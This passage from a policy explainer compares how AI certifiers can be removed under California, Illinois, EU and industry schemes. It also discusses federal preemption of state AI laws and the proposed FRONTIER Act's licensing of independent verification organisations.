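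| Scheme | Who can remove a certifier? | Must others follow? | What stops a system that loses its certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | The Government Operations Agency | Not outside California | Nothing in either law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nobody | No | The state issues no certificate; it can fine the developer for breaking the Act |
| EU AI Act | The member state, or the Commission if the state fails to act | Yes, throughout the EU | A ban on sale, for systems that need a certificate |
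| AIUC-1 | The company that owns the standard | No | Customers and insurers, if they choose |

None of these schemes works as quickly as a browser. Even in the EU, officials have to find the system and order its provider to act. A cloud platform could come closer by checking for a current certificate whenever it starts a model and refusing to run the model without one.

The platform would also need to know that it was running the system the certifier had tested. A website proves each time a customer connects that it holds the key named in its certificate, but the shop's assistant has no equivalent proof. A platform could compare fingerprints of the model, instructions and filter with those in the certificate, but it cannot check a component that runs on the shop's own computers. Any change, however small or harmless, would also produce a new fingerprint.

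### When laws conflict

Governments can weaken a company's power to refuse a certificate. A 2024 EU law on digital identity requires web browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states supervise. A browser maker with a substantiated security concern can act against such a certificate. But if the national supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its official status, the supervisor will ask the browser maker to reverse its action. In 2023, hundreds of researchers warned that the law would make it harder for browsers to remove dangerous authorities.

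In the United States, the main conflict is between federal and state law. A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption could leave a single authority in charge of AI audits, so developers could not look for a more lenient one. But if that authority became lenient, the states might be unable to do anything about it.

Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the government considers "onerous".

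The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the executive measures is a statute. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

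The administration can still influence state legislators. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI developers, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Illinois law may be a more likely target than California's or New York's because it requires an audit, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

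### A federal licence for certifiers

The most developed proposal for a single national authority is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, building on their earlier discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly compliance audit.

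The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is unusually strict with bad certifiers. The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. Outdated methods would also be grounds for revocation.

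Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for holding verifiers responsible for what happens after their assessments. This would discourage leniency, but the official would have to discover the failures, and catastrophic ones are rare. The rule could also punish honest mistakes. If a careful IVO had a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness at each of five developers, it would have a 67% chance of missing at least one. An official with only three or four IVOs might hesitate to revoke a licence, just as browser makers hesitated over Symantec.

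An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. These sanctions would be much stronger than any in the Illinois law, but the Secretary could not impose them merely because a model had failed its assessment. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

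### Override or floor

The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law as one of the targets. California's two laws would probably have survived, since SB 813 places no obligations on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

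This was narrower than the June draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a three-year override in that draft covering how developers build models. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary that replaced the override with "floor preemption". State laws that protect people better than the federal law would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

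Courts may find it hard to decide which law is more protective. Illinois requires audits of frontier model developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The July federal bill would require them for developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would need an audit only under Illinois law, while one with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion would need one only under the federal bill. The federal penalties would be higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

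A floor would let a strict state keep protecting its residents if the federal licensing office became lax. It would also leave developers with more than one set of rules, which the technology industry wants to avoid. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, and said legislators should first define what an AI audit measures. EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and that a Utah legislator on the panel also had little confidence in one.

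The November elections have made a broad override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Governors of both parties have also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

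If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, so the first compulsory audits could begin before any federal office is ready to license or remove an IVO.
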